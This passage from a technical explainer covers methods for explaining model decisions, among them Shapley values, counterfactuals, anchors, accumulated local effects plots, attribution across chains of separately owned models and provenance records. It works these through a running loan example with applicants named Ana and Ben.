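where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With 15 inputs, a subset containing one input gets 1,716 times the weight of a subset containing seven, and so does a subset containing fourteen. LIME gives high weight only to the nearly complete subsets.

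The regression can recover the Shapley values exactly even when it fits the model badly. In Ana's case, the six subsets that are neither empty nor complete each have a weight of 1/3. The fit returns the exact values, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, but its predictions are off by 0.1 for four of those subsets. A poor R² would therefore show that the inputs interact, not that the values are wrong. A list with one number per input leaves that interaction out.

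Lundberg and Lee reported that KernelSHAP needed fewer model evaluations than sampling random orders to reach a similar accuracy. Its values are still estimates when it samples only some of the subsets, and it can still require many evaluations, as in Patel's experiment, where each explanation took 60,000. The TreeSHAP variant computes the values much faster for models built from decision trees, but it is not model-agnostic because it uses the trees' internal structure.

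### The baseline determines the question

Ana's values are relative to an applicant who has nothing in their favour. This reference input is called the baseline, and changing it can completely change the explanation. The table shows Ben's Shapley values for three baselines.

| Ben compared with | Baseline score | Income | Debt | History | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An applicant with all zeros | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
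| Ana | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| All eight applicants, averaged | 0.5 | −0.225 | 0.075 | 0.05 | −0.1 |

With a baseline of all zeros, Ben's income gets 0 because it equals the baseline's. If the bank sent him this explanation, he would learn about his low debt and good history but not about the income that led to his refusal. The numbers would be correct, but they would explain why he scored higher than the worst possible applicant. Comparing him with Ana explains why he scored lower than someone who got a loan, which is much closer to what a refused applicant wants to know.

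If the baseline is a black image, a region that is already black can't get any credit, even if the model relies on it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists other common baselines, including the average input, a sample of training records, a blurred version of the image and a paraphrase of the sentence.

When the baseline is a population, the values also depend on who is in it. Ben's good history is worth 0.05 in the last row because half of the eight applicants share it. If nine in ten applicants had a good history, it would be worth 0.01, even with the same bank formula. Some researchers object that two inputs with equal effects in the formula can then get different values. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) reply in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that this is reasonable, because an unusual value moves a prediction further from the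 average.

The uniqueness result therefore guarantees a single set of Shapley values only after someone has decided what to compare the prediction with and what it means for an input to be missing, and the mathematics doesn't determine either choice.

### Filling in the missing inputs

Most models can't run with an input missing, so SHAP fills the gap with values from other records and averages the results. The two main ways to choose these values are independent filling, which draws them from all the records, and conditional filling, which draws them only from records that match the inputs SHAP has kept. Sarpong and Commey note that the two give the same results only when the inputs are statistically independent.

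Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with conditional filling, which is hard to compute, so they approximated it with independent filling. Janzing and colleagues argued that the approximation was in fact the right definition, and that estimating the conditional version more accurately would make SHAP worse.

Their main example can be adapted to a loan. A model returns 1 if the applicant's income is good and 0 if it isn't. It also receives a postcode, which it ignores. In the bank's records, the half of applicants with good incomes all live in the north, and the other half all live in the south. A northern applicant with a good income scores 1, compared with an average of 0.5. With independent filling, income gets 0.5 and the postcode gets 0. With conditional filling, each gets 0.25, because knowing that somebody lives in the north is enough to predict a score of 1. The postcode gets half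 of the credit even though changing it would never change the score.

Janzing and colleagues defend independent filling with a causal argument. The inputs entered into a program cause its output, however those inputs are related in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, one should set it and leave the others as they usually are, as independent filling does. This requires no theory about how income and postcode came to be related.

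Filling in values independently again creates impossible records, in this case southerners with good incomes. These records don't matter if the model doesn't use postcodes, but if it does, its outputs for them may be meaningless.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, argue the opposite. They treat the model's output as an estimate of a probability given all the inputs. When only some inputs are known, the conditional average is the only estimate consistent with the model, the data and the laws of probability. The value assigned to an input then reflects how much information it carries about the output. This argument is sound if the goal is to learn what the inputs reveal. But researchers must estimate how the missing inputs vary for every subset of known ones. Filtering the records for exact matches soon leaves too few, so they use statistical approximations or train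 another model to fill the gaps, and errors in either affect the explanation.

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) connects the disagreement to a debate about indirect influence, which is also why cohort Shapley's treatment of race is controversial. An auditor who suspects that income is a proxy for where people live might well want the postcode to appear in the explanation, but its appearance would mislead a southern applicant who wanted a higher score.

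*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third way, which is to set the known inputs and let their effects spread to the others. If paying off debts improves a person's credit history, part of the history's effect on the prediction is attributed to low debt, but none of income's effect is attributed to a postcode that is merely associated with income. The drawback is that somebody has to know which inputs affect which.

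Janzing and colleagues seem to be right if the aim is to find what a model's output depends on. A conditional explanation describes the model and the population together, and a reader can't separate their effects using the numbers alone. But independent filling is only as reliable as the model's outputs for improbable applicants, so it is worth checking how many of the filled-in records could really occur. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

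### Three choices behind each method

Covert and colleagues describe what they call removal-based explanations by three choices: how to remove an input, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarize the results as one answer per input. They described 26 published methods this way and tested more than 60 new ones that combine the choices differently. The table shows how four well-known methods fit this framework, including occlusion, which hides one part of an image at a time, and permutation importance, which shuffles one column of a dataset. LIME has two rows because it removes patches of an image and columns of tabular data in different ways.

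| Method | How it removes inputs | Behaviour it measures | How it summarizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Sets them to zero | One prediction | Removes one input at a time |
| LIME for images | Replaces them with a default, such as grey | One prediction | Fits a linear formula |
| LIME for tables | Draws a different value for each | One prediction | Fits a linear formula |
| SHAP | Averages over values from other records | One prediction | Shapley values |
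| Permutation importance | Uses values from other records | Error over a whole dataset | Removes one input at a time |

Some methods don't fully remove the input. Blurring an image hides small details, but large shapes such as a mountain remain visible. LIME for tables replaces a value with one that differs from the original, so the replacement still depends on the original. Covert and colleagues count neither method as complete removal.

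The choice of which behaviour to explain can matter just as much, even for the same applicant and model. Debt gets 0.2 in an explanation of Ana's score. If we instead explain the bank's decision, with 1 for a loan and 0 for a refusal, income gets 1 and the other inputs get 0, because the decision depends only on income.

Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, found that even the sign of a Shapley value can depend on which form of the model's output is explained. They studied a standard credit-style model with two independent inputs, whose output can be read as log-odds (a scale without upper or lower limits), as a probability, or as a decision to accept or reject. If an applicant is exactly average on both inputs, in a population that the model tends to accept, both inputs get a Shapley value of 0 on the log-odds scale, since neither moves the score from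 its average. For the probability and the decision, both get positive Shapley values, because learning that an input is average rules out the very poor levels that would have led to a rejection. An input very close to the average can therefore count against an applicant on one scale and in their favour on another. The Shapley values for the decision also jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can receive quite different explanations.

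Permutation importance instead measures how much the model's accuracy depends on an input. Suppose all eight of the bank's decisions in the original table are correct. Shuffling income among the applicants would reduce the accuracy from 100 per cent to about 50 per cent on average. Shuffling debt would change the scores but none of the decisions, so debt would have no importance. Calculating permutation importance requires the correct answers. An input that strongly affects the predictions can also have low importance if it makes them worse about as often as it makes them better.

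The choice of summary determines how joint effects are counted. Removing each of Ana's inputs on its own lowers her score by 0.5 for income, 0.3 for debt and 0.1 for history. These sum to 0.9, although her score is only 0.7 above the baseline, because the joint effect of income and debt, 0.2, is counted twice. Adding each input on its own to an applicant with all zeros raises the score by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which leaves out the joint effect.

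Removing one input at a time fails when either of two inputs is enough on its own. If a bank lent to anyone with a good income or good savings, an applicant with both would still get the loan after losing either one. Income and savings would each get a score of 0, as if neither mattered, while the Shapley value of each would be 0.5.

Covert and colleagues also showed that LIME's regression can produce most of these summaries with different weights. If only the full input and the copies with one input missing have weight, the regression gives the same result as removing inputs one at a time. KernelSHAP's weights give Shapley values. Equal weights give Banzhaf values, which come from the study of voting power and average an input's contribution over all subsets instead of all orders. The equal-weight fit in the previous section gave Ana's Banzhaf values, which match her Shapley values because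 her inputs interact only in a pair. If the bank instead added a bonus of 0.3 for having all three inputs favourable, each input would get 0.1 of it as a Shapley value but only 0.075 as a Banzhaf value, so the Banzhaf shares would add up to 0.075 less than the bonus.

Covert and colleagues consider the Shapley value the most complete summary because it includes interactions and accounts for the whole difference from the baseline. Two of the three had introduced SHAP, but the examples above support both points. However, computing exact Shapley values for thirty inputs takes over a billion queries, compared with 31 for removing the inputs one at a time with a fixed baseline.

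Explanations of the same prediction often disagree, as might be expected with so many choices. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. The disagreement alone doesn't show that any of the methods is wrong, since they may have been measuring different things.

### Counterfactual explanations

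A counterfactual explanation describes what would have got Ben the loan, which he may care about more than how to divide up his score. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) defines it as a statement that the model returned one result because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned another if those variables had been different and everything else the same. Ideally, it describes the closest possible world with a different result, meaning the one that requires the smallest change.

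In mathematical terms, the search looks for an altered input x′ that minimizes

distance(x, x′), subject to f(x′) being the desired decision

Testing every change to just one of Ben's inputs takes three queries. Of these changes, only a good income would get him the loan, by raising his score to 0.9. High debt or a poor history would lower it to 0.3. With a good income, Ben would have the same inputs as Ana, which is why she was such an informative baseline for him.

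This search needs only the model's decisions, not its scores, but the number of combinations to test grows quickly as more inputs are changed at once. With 30 yes-or-no inputs, there are 30 single changes, 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. If the model is smooth and its gradients are available, standard optimization methods are much faster.

A decision can have several counterfactuals. If the bank lowered its threshold to 0.4, Ben would get his loan, but an applicant with a poor income, high debt and a good history would still be refused with a score of 0.3. That applicant could get a loan either by earning more or by paying off debt. Which change is smaller depends on the measure of distance. Comparing an extra £2,000 of income with an extra year of credit history requires choosing a scale, and according to the 2017 paper, the right choice depends on the circumstances. The paper suggests giving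 people several different counterfactuals, which also helps when the closest one is of no practical use.

Some changes are impossible for the person concerned. Ben can't become younger, and if he is retired on a fixed pension, he may not be able to raise his income. The bank could exclude such inputs from the search and report only changes that he could make. This would be sensible if Ben wanted advice, but it could hide the reason for the refusal. If the bank had rejected him because of his age, he would need to know that to challenge the decision.

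A change that would alter the model's decision may also fail in practice. The definition holds every other input constant, but Ben might have to change jobs to earn more, and a bank that considered time with an employer might then lower his score. The 2017 paper suggests that counterfactuals can change several variables together, such as income and career, to describe a more realistic future. This requires some knowledge of how the variables are related, which the basic method does not need.

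For images, the smallest change that alters a model's output is often useless as an explanation. Researchers who study adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, use almost the same search. They find tiny changes, usually spread over many pixels, that people can barely see but that make a classifier return a completely different label. A camera would probably not produce the altered picture. The 2017 paper concludes that the altered input has to be realistic as well as close to the original, and that counterfactuals were not yet reliable for data such as photographs.

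The main argument for counterfactuals is that people can use them without understanding the model. The 2017 paper contrasts them with local surrogates such as LIME's, which must give up some accuracy to be simpler or to describe a larger region, and it was unclear whether people without training could interpret those surrogates. A counterfactual is also easy to verify with one query. But it gives much less information than a surrogate, since Ben learns one way to get a loan and nothing about how his other inputs affected his score. Each counterfactual also reveals a point just across the model's decision boundary, which can help somebody copy the model.

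### Rules that hold a prediction fixed

An anchor is a rule about a few of the inputs that is enough to keep a decision the same, whereas a counterfactual shows what would change it. When the rule holds, changing the other inputs almost never changes the prediction. For Ben, the anchor is "if income is unfavourable, refuse". This rule applies to half of the applicants and is always correct for them, since all four applicants with an unfavourable income are refused. If the bank raised its threshold to 0.7, Ana's anchor would need both a good income and low debt.

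The rule has an advantage over a list of coefficients because its conditions define which inputs it applies to. LIME's formula for Ana does not show how different another applicant can be before the formula stops being accurate. However, an input close to a decision boundary may need a long rule that covers almost nobody else.

In *Programs as Black-Box Explanations*, Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016) had earlier proposed explaining predictions with short programs made of if-then conditions, logic and arithmetic. Their prototype altered an input many times, as LIME does, and then searched at random for a small program that reproduced the model's outputs on the altered copies. They tried it on census and hospital records, using models that included decision trees, whose real rules they could read. For one hospital prediction, the program came close to the tree's real rule but left out the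 condition that the patient was alive. The altered copies probably included few dead patients, so this omission would have reduced the program's accuracy only slightly. An anchor can fail in the same way because it is also tested on a sample of altered inputs.

### Plots of a model's overall behaviour

Changing inputs can also help describe a whole model. A partial dependence plot shows how the average prediction changes as one input changes. To draw it, one sets the input to the same value in every record, averages the model's outputs, and repeats this for other values. In the loan model, the average score is 0.7 when everyone has a good income and 0.3 when nobody does. It is 0.6 when everyone has low debt and 0.4 when nobody does. This difference of 0.2 is slightly misleading, because low debt adds 0.3 for some applicants and 0.1 for the others. Drawing a separate line for each applicant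 would show both effects.

Partial dependence has the same weakness as independent filling. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) illustrates it with 200 simulated records in which two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are nearly equal. To find the average prediction when x₁ is 0.3, partial dependence combines 0.3 with every value of x₂ in the data, including values near 0 and 1, which never occur with 0.3 in the records.

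One remedy is to average only over records in which x₁ is already close to 0.3, but this has the same problem as conditional filling. If the model adds x₁ and x₂, raising x₁ alone by 1 raises the output by 1. In the data, x₂ also rises by 1, so the plot would show a rise of 2, all of it attributed to x₁.

Apley's solution, the accumulated local effects plot, shows how the prediction changes when one input changes slightly, for records with values near that point. The method divides the range of x₁ into short intervals. For each record in an interval, it queries the model with x₁ at the lower end and again at the upper end, leaving x₂ unchanged, and takes the difference. It averages these differences within each interval and adds the averages from left to right. The records stay realistic because x₁ moves only a little, and the effect of x₂ cancels in the subtraction, so the plot for the example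 above shows the correct rise of 1.

The method also takes less computation, since it needs only two queries per record. For Apley's 200 records that is 400 queries, whereas a partial dependence plot with 50 points would take 10,000. The user still has to choose the intervals. Short intervals contain few records, which makes the averages noisy, and long intervals bring back the unrealistic combinations the method was designed to avoid.

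## How can a chain of separately owned models be explained?

The methods described so far need someone who can change an applicant's details and see how the final score changes. In lending, there may be no such person. One of the inputs to a bank's model is often a credit score produced by a credit bureau's model, and each company can query only its own model.

If the bank explains only its own model, Ana learns that her bureau score helped her but not what determined that score. *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2022) discusses this problem for consumer scores, which are predictions about a person's creditworthiness, health or fraud risk that companies feed into other models. Nearly every American consumer has such scores. A proxy for race could affect a loan through one of them without appearing in the bank's explanation.

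Buying extra scores from the bureau is rarely practical. According to *AI Supply Chains* (2025), sending another company's model all the queries that LIME needs could raise the cost of using it by several orders of magnitude.

### Passing contributions back along the chain

In Chen and colleagues' method, each company explains only its own model. The bank works out how much each of its inputs contributed, treating the bureau score like any other input. It tells the bureau how much the score contributed, and the bureau divides that amount among its own inputs.

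To see how this works, we can change the loan example so that the bank no longer sees debt and history directly. The bureau combines them into a score s, and the bank uses s with income:

s = 0.6 × debt + 0.4 × history

score = 0.2 + 0.3 × income + 0.4 × income × s

Ana still scores 0.9 and an applicant with all zeros still scores 0.2, which leaves 0.7 to explain. The bank has only two inputs, income and the bureau score s, so there are two orders to average. If income comes first, it adds 0.3 and s then adds 0.4. If s comes first, it adds nothing and income then adds 0.7. The Shapley values are therefore 0.5 for income and 0.2 for s. Low debt accounts for 0.6 of Ana's bureau score and good history for 0.4, so the bureau splits the 0.2 into 0.12 for debt and 0.08 for history.

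In general, the bureau gives its input j

φⱼ × ψ / (s(x) − s(b))

where φⱼ is the input's Shapley value in the bureau's own model, ψ is the contribution that the bank assigned to s, and the denominator is the difference between the applicant's bureau score and the baseline's. The values φⱼ sum to that difference, so the bureau's shares always sum to ψ. If the bureau had itself bought a score from a third company, that company would repeat the step.

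The companies must use the same baseline. If the bank compared Ana with the all-zero applicant but the bureau compared her with somebody who had high debt and a good history, the bureau would assign the whole 0.2 to debt. The total would still be 0.7, so checking the sum would not reveal the mistake. When the baseline is a sample of people, the companies have to do the calculation for each person separately and then average the results.

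### When do the parts add up?

Substituting the bureau's formula into the bank's gives a single formula for the whole chain:

score = 0.2 + 0.3 × income + 0.24 × income × debt + 0.16 × income × history

Its Shapley values for Ana are also 0.5, 0.12 and 0.08, so passing the contributions back gave the exact answer. This works because the bureau's formula is additive, meaning that low debt always adds the same amount to s, and because each extra point of s has the same effect on the bank's output for any given income. Chen and colleagues prove that their method is exact when every model in the chain is linear, and describe it as an approximation otherwise.

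Changing either formula can break the agreement. The table shows Ana's values for income, debt and history, in that order, for the original chain and two variants.

| Chain | Passed back | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Original formulas | 0.5, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.5, 0.12, 0.08 |
| Bureau gives s = 1 only for low debt and good history together, otherwise 0 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.433, 0.133, 0.133 |
| Bank adds the 0.4 for a good income only if s is at least 0.5 | 0.5, 0.12, 0.08 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 |

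In the second row, the bonus of 0.4 requires all three inputs to be favourable, so each should get a third of it. The bank sees only income and s, so it gives income half of the bonus.

The last row is more troubling because Ana would learn that her history contributed 0.08, when history never affects anybody's loan score. Low debt alone raises s to 0.6, which is enough for the bonus, but a good history alone raises it only to 0.4, which is too low. The bank and the bureau have both explained their own models correctly, so correct attributions for each model don't always combine into a correct attribution for the whole chain.

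The division in the bureau's rule can also cause trouble. If low debt and a poor history cancel out, so that the applicant and the baseline have equal bureau scores, the rule sets both shares to 0 to avoid dividing by zero. If the bureau scores are almost equal but fall on opposite sides of a threshold at the bank, the rule divides by a tiny difference and can return huge positive and negative shares that still add up to the right total.

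In these cases, the bureau does not know how the bank uses its score. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) argues more generally that "Composition itself requires explanation". Its example is a medical model in which one part computes a risk from age and another computes one from blood pressure. Understanding both parts does not show whether the model adds the two risks or multiplies them. According to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026), explanations of the parts are enough if they reproduce how each component works, because joining them as in the original system must then recover the behaviour of the whole. The bank's and bureau's formulas meet this condition, but a list of contributions for one applicant does not, because nobody could reconstruct the formulas from it.

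### The home-equity loan experiment

Chen and colleagues tested their method, G-DeepSHAP, on real homeowners' applications for credit secured on their homes. The task was to predict whether an applicant would repay within two years. They removed an existing risk score from the data because it was opaque, and divided the remaining 22 inputs among three simulated companies. An earlier version of the paper (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) lists the details. A "fraud" model built from decision trees received three inputs, such as the age of the applicant's oldest account. A neural network received nine inputs about payment history and produced a credit score. The bank's model, also built from trees, received the other two models' scores and the remaining ten inputs.

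Explaining the bank's model alone showed that the fraud and credit scores were extremely important. Passing their contributions back through the models that produced the scores showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the oldest account, and the credit score on the time since the last missed payment.

Chen and colleagues tested the explanations by ablation. For each of 1,000 applicants, they set the five inputs with the largest positive contributions to baseline values and measured how far the average prediction fell. They then did the same for the five inputs with the most negative contributions, which should make the prediction rise. They compared G-DeepSHAP with LIME, KernelSHAP and IME, which estimates Shapley values by sampling. Those three methods were given access to the whole chain. G-DeepSHAP performed about as well as KernelSHAP and IME and was several orders of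 magnitude faster. It was also about ten times faster than LIME, which did much worse on the test.

This is good evidence that the method finds the most important inputs in a realistic chain. It is weaker evidence about the sizes of the contributions, since a test that removes the top five inputs would often miss an error such as 0.1 instead of 0.133. The test also did not cover cooperation between companies, because one team trained all three models, including the "fraud" model, to predict repayment. Chen and colleagues recommend the method mainly for debugging and for finding patterns worth investigating. For high-stakes decisions they prefer exact calculations or readable models, but they note that neither is feasible when several companies keep their models private.

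G-DeepSHAP is fast because each owner can look inside its own model. The owners of tree models use TreeSHAP, and the owner of the neural network uses DeepLIFT, which traces contributions back through the network's layers. The method is modular in both senses, since it explains one component at a time and lets each owner choose an attribution technique, but it is not strictly a black-box method. An owner with only query access could use KernelSHAP instead, though it would take more computation. LIME would not be suitable because its coefficients need not sum to the difference between the model's output and the baseline output.

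The method also requires the companies to cooperate and the bank to trust the bureau's split. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of who is affected when AI supply chains fail, finds few or no standards for explanations that cross company boundaries.

### Errors in longer chains

Estimation errors are another reason explanations of the parts may not combine correctly. *AI Supply Chains* considers a hiring tool whose developer buys services that process CVs and recommendation letters. Each supplier sends a LIME-style explanation of its own model, and the developer combines these explanations by multiplying their slopes, following the chain rule from calculus. In Ana's case, low debt raises s by 0.6 and each point of s raises her loan score by 0.4, so low debt raises the loan score by 0.24.

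In practice, every supplier estimates its slopes from a limited number of queries, and each multiplication carries earlier errors forward. The main theorem in *AI Supply Chains* gives an upper bound on the error that can grow exponentially with the number of models, even when all the models are smooth and their errors are independent. A law requiring explanations would therefore have to limit the length of the chain or require greater accuracy from suppliers in longer chains.

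Simulations with small neural networks showed the same tendency. As chains became longer, or each model had more suppliers, the combined explanation agreed less with a LIME explanation of the whole system. To reverse a decision, a person also consistently had to change their details more if they followed the combined explanation than if they followed the LIME one, so a rejected candidate relying on the combined explanation would waste effort. The exact size of this effect is uncertain because the models were trained on artificial data and the LIME explanations were estimated from only 50 or 100 samples.

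### Retrieval systems

Many question-answering systems are also chains. In retrieval-augmented generation, a retriever searches a collection for relevant documents, and a language model, called the generator, uses them to write an answer.

Sudhi, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Towards End-to-End Model-Agnostic Explanations for RAG Systems*, explain both the retriever and the generator from the outside. For the retriever, they remove one word at a time from a document and measure how its similarity to the question changes. For the generator, they remove one sentence at a time from the prompt and compare the new answer with the original. The sentences the method picked out agreed fairly well with those users had marked as important, with an F1 score (which penalizes both missed and wrongly chosen sentences) of 76.9 per cent. This agreement shows that the explanations are plausible, but not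 that they are faithful. Like other methods that remove one part at a time, this one can miss a fact that appears in two places.

Even if the explanations of a retriever and a generator are both right, they may have little to do with each other. Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, used gradients to explain two retrievers and estimated Shapley values to find which documents three generators relied on. To keep the answers comparable, they held the original answer fixed and measured how its probability changed when they removed documents. The generators often ignored the document that the retriever had ranked highest, or relied mainly on one that it had ranked lower. In some set-ups, such mismatches affected over 70 per cent of queries, for which an accurate explanation of the retriever's top choice would not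 have explained the answer.

The bureau's rule can't connect the two explanations, because the retriever passes on documents instead of a number the rule could divide. Randl and colleagues instead measure how well the two parts agree. They take the average retriever score of the documents the generator relied on, subtract the average for the others, and divide by the largest difference possible if the generator relied on the same number of documents. For example, if three documents have scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and the generator relied only on the one with 0.8, the result is 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.5. A result of 1 means the generator relied on the retriever's top choices.

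### Sharing credit among components and agents

Shapley values can also divide credit among a system's components instead of its inputs. This is now common for AI agents, which are language models given tools and instructions for carrying out multi-step tasks. *Understanding and Optimizing Agentic Workflows via Shapley value* (2025) uses Shapley values to score an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules, and reports that combining high-scoring modules improves performance predictably.

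Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, found less predictable results. He tested all 32 combinations of five components with a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, on questions that require facts from several documents. Tool use had a Shapley value of 0.177 and planning −0.029, so adding planning made the agent worse on average. Reflection, in which the agent reviews its own work, had a slightly positive value of 0.004, but adding it to an agent with only tools lowered the score from 0.233 to 0.193 over ten runs. Reflection had a much higher value on mathematics problems, and adding it to tools helped when the model had 70 billion parameters. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the strongest model tested, the combinations he compared scored almost the same. A component's Shapley value therefore describes its average effect in one system on one task, and is a poor guide to whether a particular agent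 should include it.

Calculating such credit takes a lot of computation when each component is itself an agent, because the system has to run again for every combination of agents. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) calls the full calculation intractable and removes one agent at a time instead. Removing an agent can also change what all the later agents do. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, avoid reruns by having a language model trace each part of the final answer back through the record of a single run. They then calculate Shapley values from the groups of agents sufficient to support each part. With three agents answering medical questions, this took 85.7 per cent fewer calls to the model, the same saving as replacing seven runs with one. The ranking of agents mostly matched the ranking from the full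 calculation, with a correlation of 0.814. However, the method relies on the language model to judge which statements support which, and Jiang and colleagues do not claim that only one way of tracing them is correct.

Assigning credit accurately matters more when the agents have different owners. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) suggests using Shapley values to price each provider's contribution, after subtracting the cost of running its agent, so an error in the explanation would lead to an incorrect payment.

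It is hard to identify which model in a chain caused a failure. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected records of failures from 127 multi-agent systems and asked language models to find the cause. The best method named the responsible agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the decisive step in only 14.2 per cent. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes the assumption that each failure has a single correct cause, and finds that language models do well when the test accepts several defensible answers. The same ambiguity can arise in lending. If the bureau underestimated Ben's score and the bank misread his income, either error alone might have been enough to get him refused. In that case, correcting only one would not get him the loan, and each company could truthfully say that its own error made no difference.

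## How can an explanation be built from a record of the decision process?

Queries to a model can't show whether the bureau sent the bank the wrong figures for Ben or the bank misread the right ones. To find out, somebody has to know which data each company used, where the data came from and what happened at each step. A company that logs these things as they happen can build an explanation from the log without querying the model.

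### Process-based and outcome-based explanations

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), wrote guidance on explaining AI decisions with the Alan Turing Institute, a national research centre. One part, *What goes into an explanation?*, distinguishes two kinds of explanation. An outcome-based explanation gives the reasons for one result in everyday language, such as why Ben scored 0.4. A process-based explanation shows that an organisation followed good practice when it designed and used the system, for example by testing the model for bias before using it on applicants.

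The ICO applies this distinction to six subjects: the reasons for a decision, responsibility, data, fairness, safety and performance, and wider impact. For data, the process-based part covers how the bank collected and checked the records used to train the model, and the outcome-based part covers which data about Ben went into his decision. Responsibility is almost entirely about process, because it concerns who built the system, who answers for it and whom Ben can ask for a human review.

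A process-based explanation can be true without helping Ben understand his own case, since a bank that tested its model carefully can still give it the wrong income for him. A record of the decision process can help explain both the process and Ben's case, because it can show who approved the model and which credit report the bank used for him.

The 2020 guidance is based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law whose main rules the UK kept after leaving the EU. Parliament has since passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the ICO says all the Act's data protection provisions are now in force. The distinction between process and outcome does not depend on the Act, but anyone using the guidance to determine current legal duties would need to check it against the amended law.

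### Recording Ben's refusal

The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, publishes PROV, a vocabulary for recording provenance, or where something came from and how it came about. PROV has three basic terms. An entity is a thing, such as an application, a dataset or a trained model. An activity is something that happened, such as scoring the application. An agent is a person, an organisation or a piece of software that is responsible for an entity or an activity. Links between them show, for example, that an activity used one entity and generated another.

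Suppose the bank takes Ben's income from his application, gets his debt and history from the bureau, and scores him with its original formula. A loan officer reviews every application that scores at least 0.4 but less than 0.5. Ben scores 0.4, and the officer refuses the loan. The record might look like this.

| Entry | Type | Links |
|---|---|---|
| Application, with an unfavourable income | Entity | Ben supplied it |
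| Credit report, with low debt and a good history | Entity | The bureau supplied it |
| Scoring model, version 3 | Entity | The bank trained it on past loans |
| Scoring | Activity | Used the application, report and model; the bank's computer ran it |
| Score of 0.4 | Entity | The scoring generated it |
| Review | Activity | Used the score, application and report; officer 7 carried it out |
| Refusal | Entity | The review generated it; officer 7 is responsible |

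The agents are Ben, the bureau, the bank, and the computer and officer that acted on the bank's behalf. The links form a graph, so a program can trace the refusal back to every source.

### From a record to a sentence

In *Addressing Regulatory Requirements on Explanations for Automated Decisions with Provenance*, Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2020) turned records of the decision process into written explanations. They worked with the ICO for three months and built an online demonstrator of a fictional lender. The lender's model predicts the probability that a borrower will fail to repay. The system rejects applications above 50 per cent, approves those below 20 per cent, and sends the rest to a simulated loan officer. Each step writes PROV entries as it runs.

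The full graph contains far too much detail for an applicant. For each question that the demonstrator answers, Huynh and colleagues therefore wrote a query, which extracts the relevant part of the graph, and a sentence template with gaps for the results. If Ben asked whether a computer alone had refused him, a program of this kind would work as follows:

1. The query starts at the refusal and follows the link back to the activity that generated it, which is the review.
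2. It finds a label marking the review as a human-led activity, and collects the officer and the entities that the review used.
3. The program puts these into the gaps in the template.
4. Language software corrects the grammar and returns a sentence such as "No. Officer 7 reviewed your score, your application and a report from the credit bureau."

Every word comes from the template or the record, so the program can't make up a reason, as a language model might when explaining its own reasoning. But it will repeat any mistake in the record. If an engineer forgot to label the review as human-led, the query wouldn't find it, and if the template was carelessly written, Ben could then read that no person had been involved.

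### What the record can answer

Huynh and colleagues identified 13 types of question in workshops with ICO experts. Eight are questions an applicant might ask about whether the decision was automated, which data the lender used or ignored, where the data came from, whether they are correct and recent, and whether the lender treated the applicant fairly. The other five concern the lender, including how accurate its system is and who was responsible for each step.

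The demonstrator answers eight of the 13 types. Huynh and colleagues left out the three about fairness and bias because experts don't agree on how to define those terms. They also left out how the lender makes choices such as the threshold, and how often it rechecks the system, because the answers depend on human work outside the software. These last two omissions are awkward for a process-based approach, because somebody has to write down why the lender chose 0.5 as its threshold, whereas software can log Ben's score automatically.

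The answer about accuracy may be the most useful to a refused applicant. It lists the figures the lender received from other companies and those it calculated itself, such as the ratio of debt to income. If the bureau had wrongly recorded a missed payment, Ben could spot it there and ask for a correction.

The record can't explain why the model returned 0.4. It represents the scoring as a single activity with inputs and an output, so it would look the same if the model had ignored Ben's credit history. Huynh and colleagues acknowledge that the record shows that data reached the model, but not whether the data affected the result. To find that out, they suggest calculating each input's marginal contribution, as Shapley values do.

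It can even be unclear what counts as using data. In September 2026, the demonstrator on the Open Provenance website gave one approved applicant a list of 20 kinds of data that the lender had "considered", including the applicant's job title. A separate answer listed seven kinds that the lender had excluded, all of which were also among the 20. The first list probably covers everything the lender received, and the second what it discarded before scoring. If so, both answers are correct, but an applicant who read only the first would think their job title might have mattered.

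### Did the human review mean anything?

A record can show that an officer took part in a decision without showing whether the officer thought about the case. In the main worked example from Huynh and colleagues, an applicant asked to borrow $35,000. The model estimated a 35 per cent probability of non-payment and recommended approval, but the officer rejected the application. According to the record, the whole assessment took less than half a second, because the officer was simulated. A real officer who clicked "refuse" without opening the file would leave the same entries, though the times might reveal this if the bank recorded them and somebody checked.

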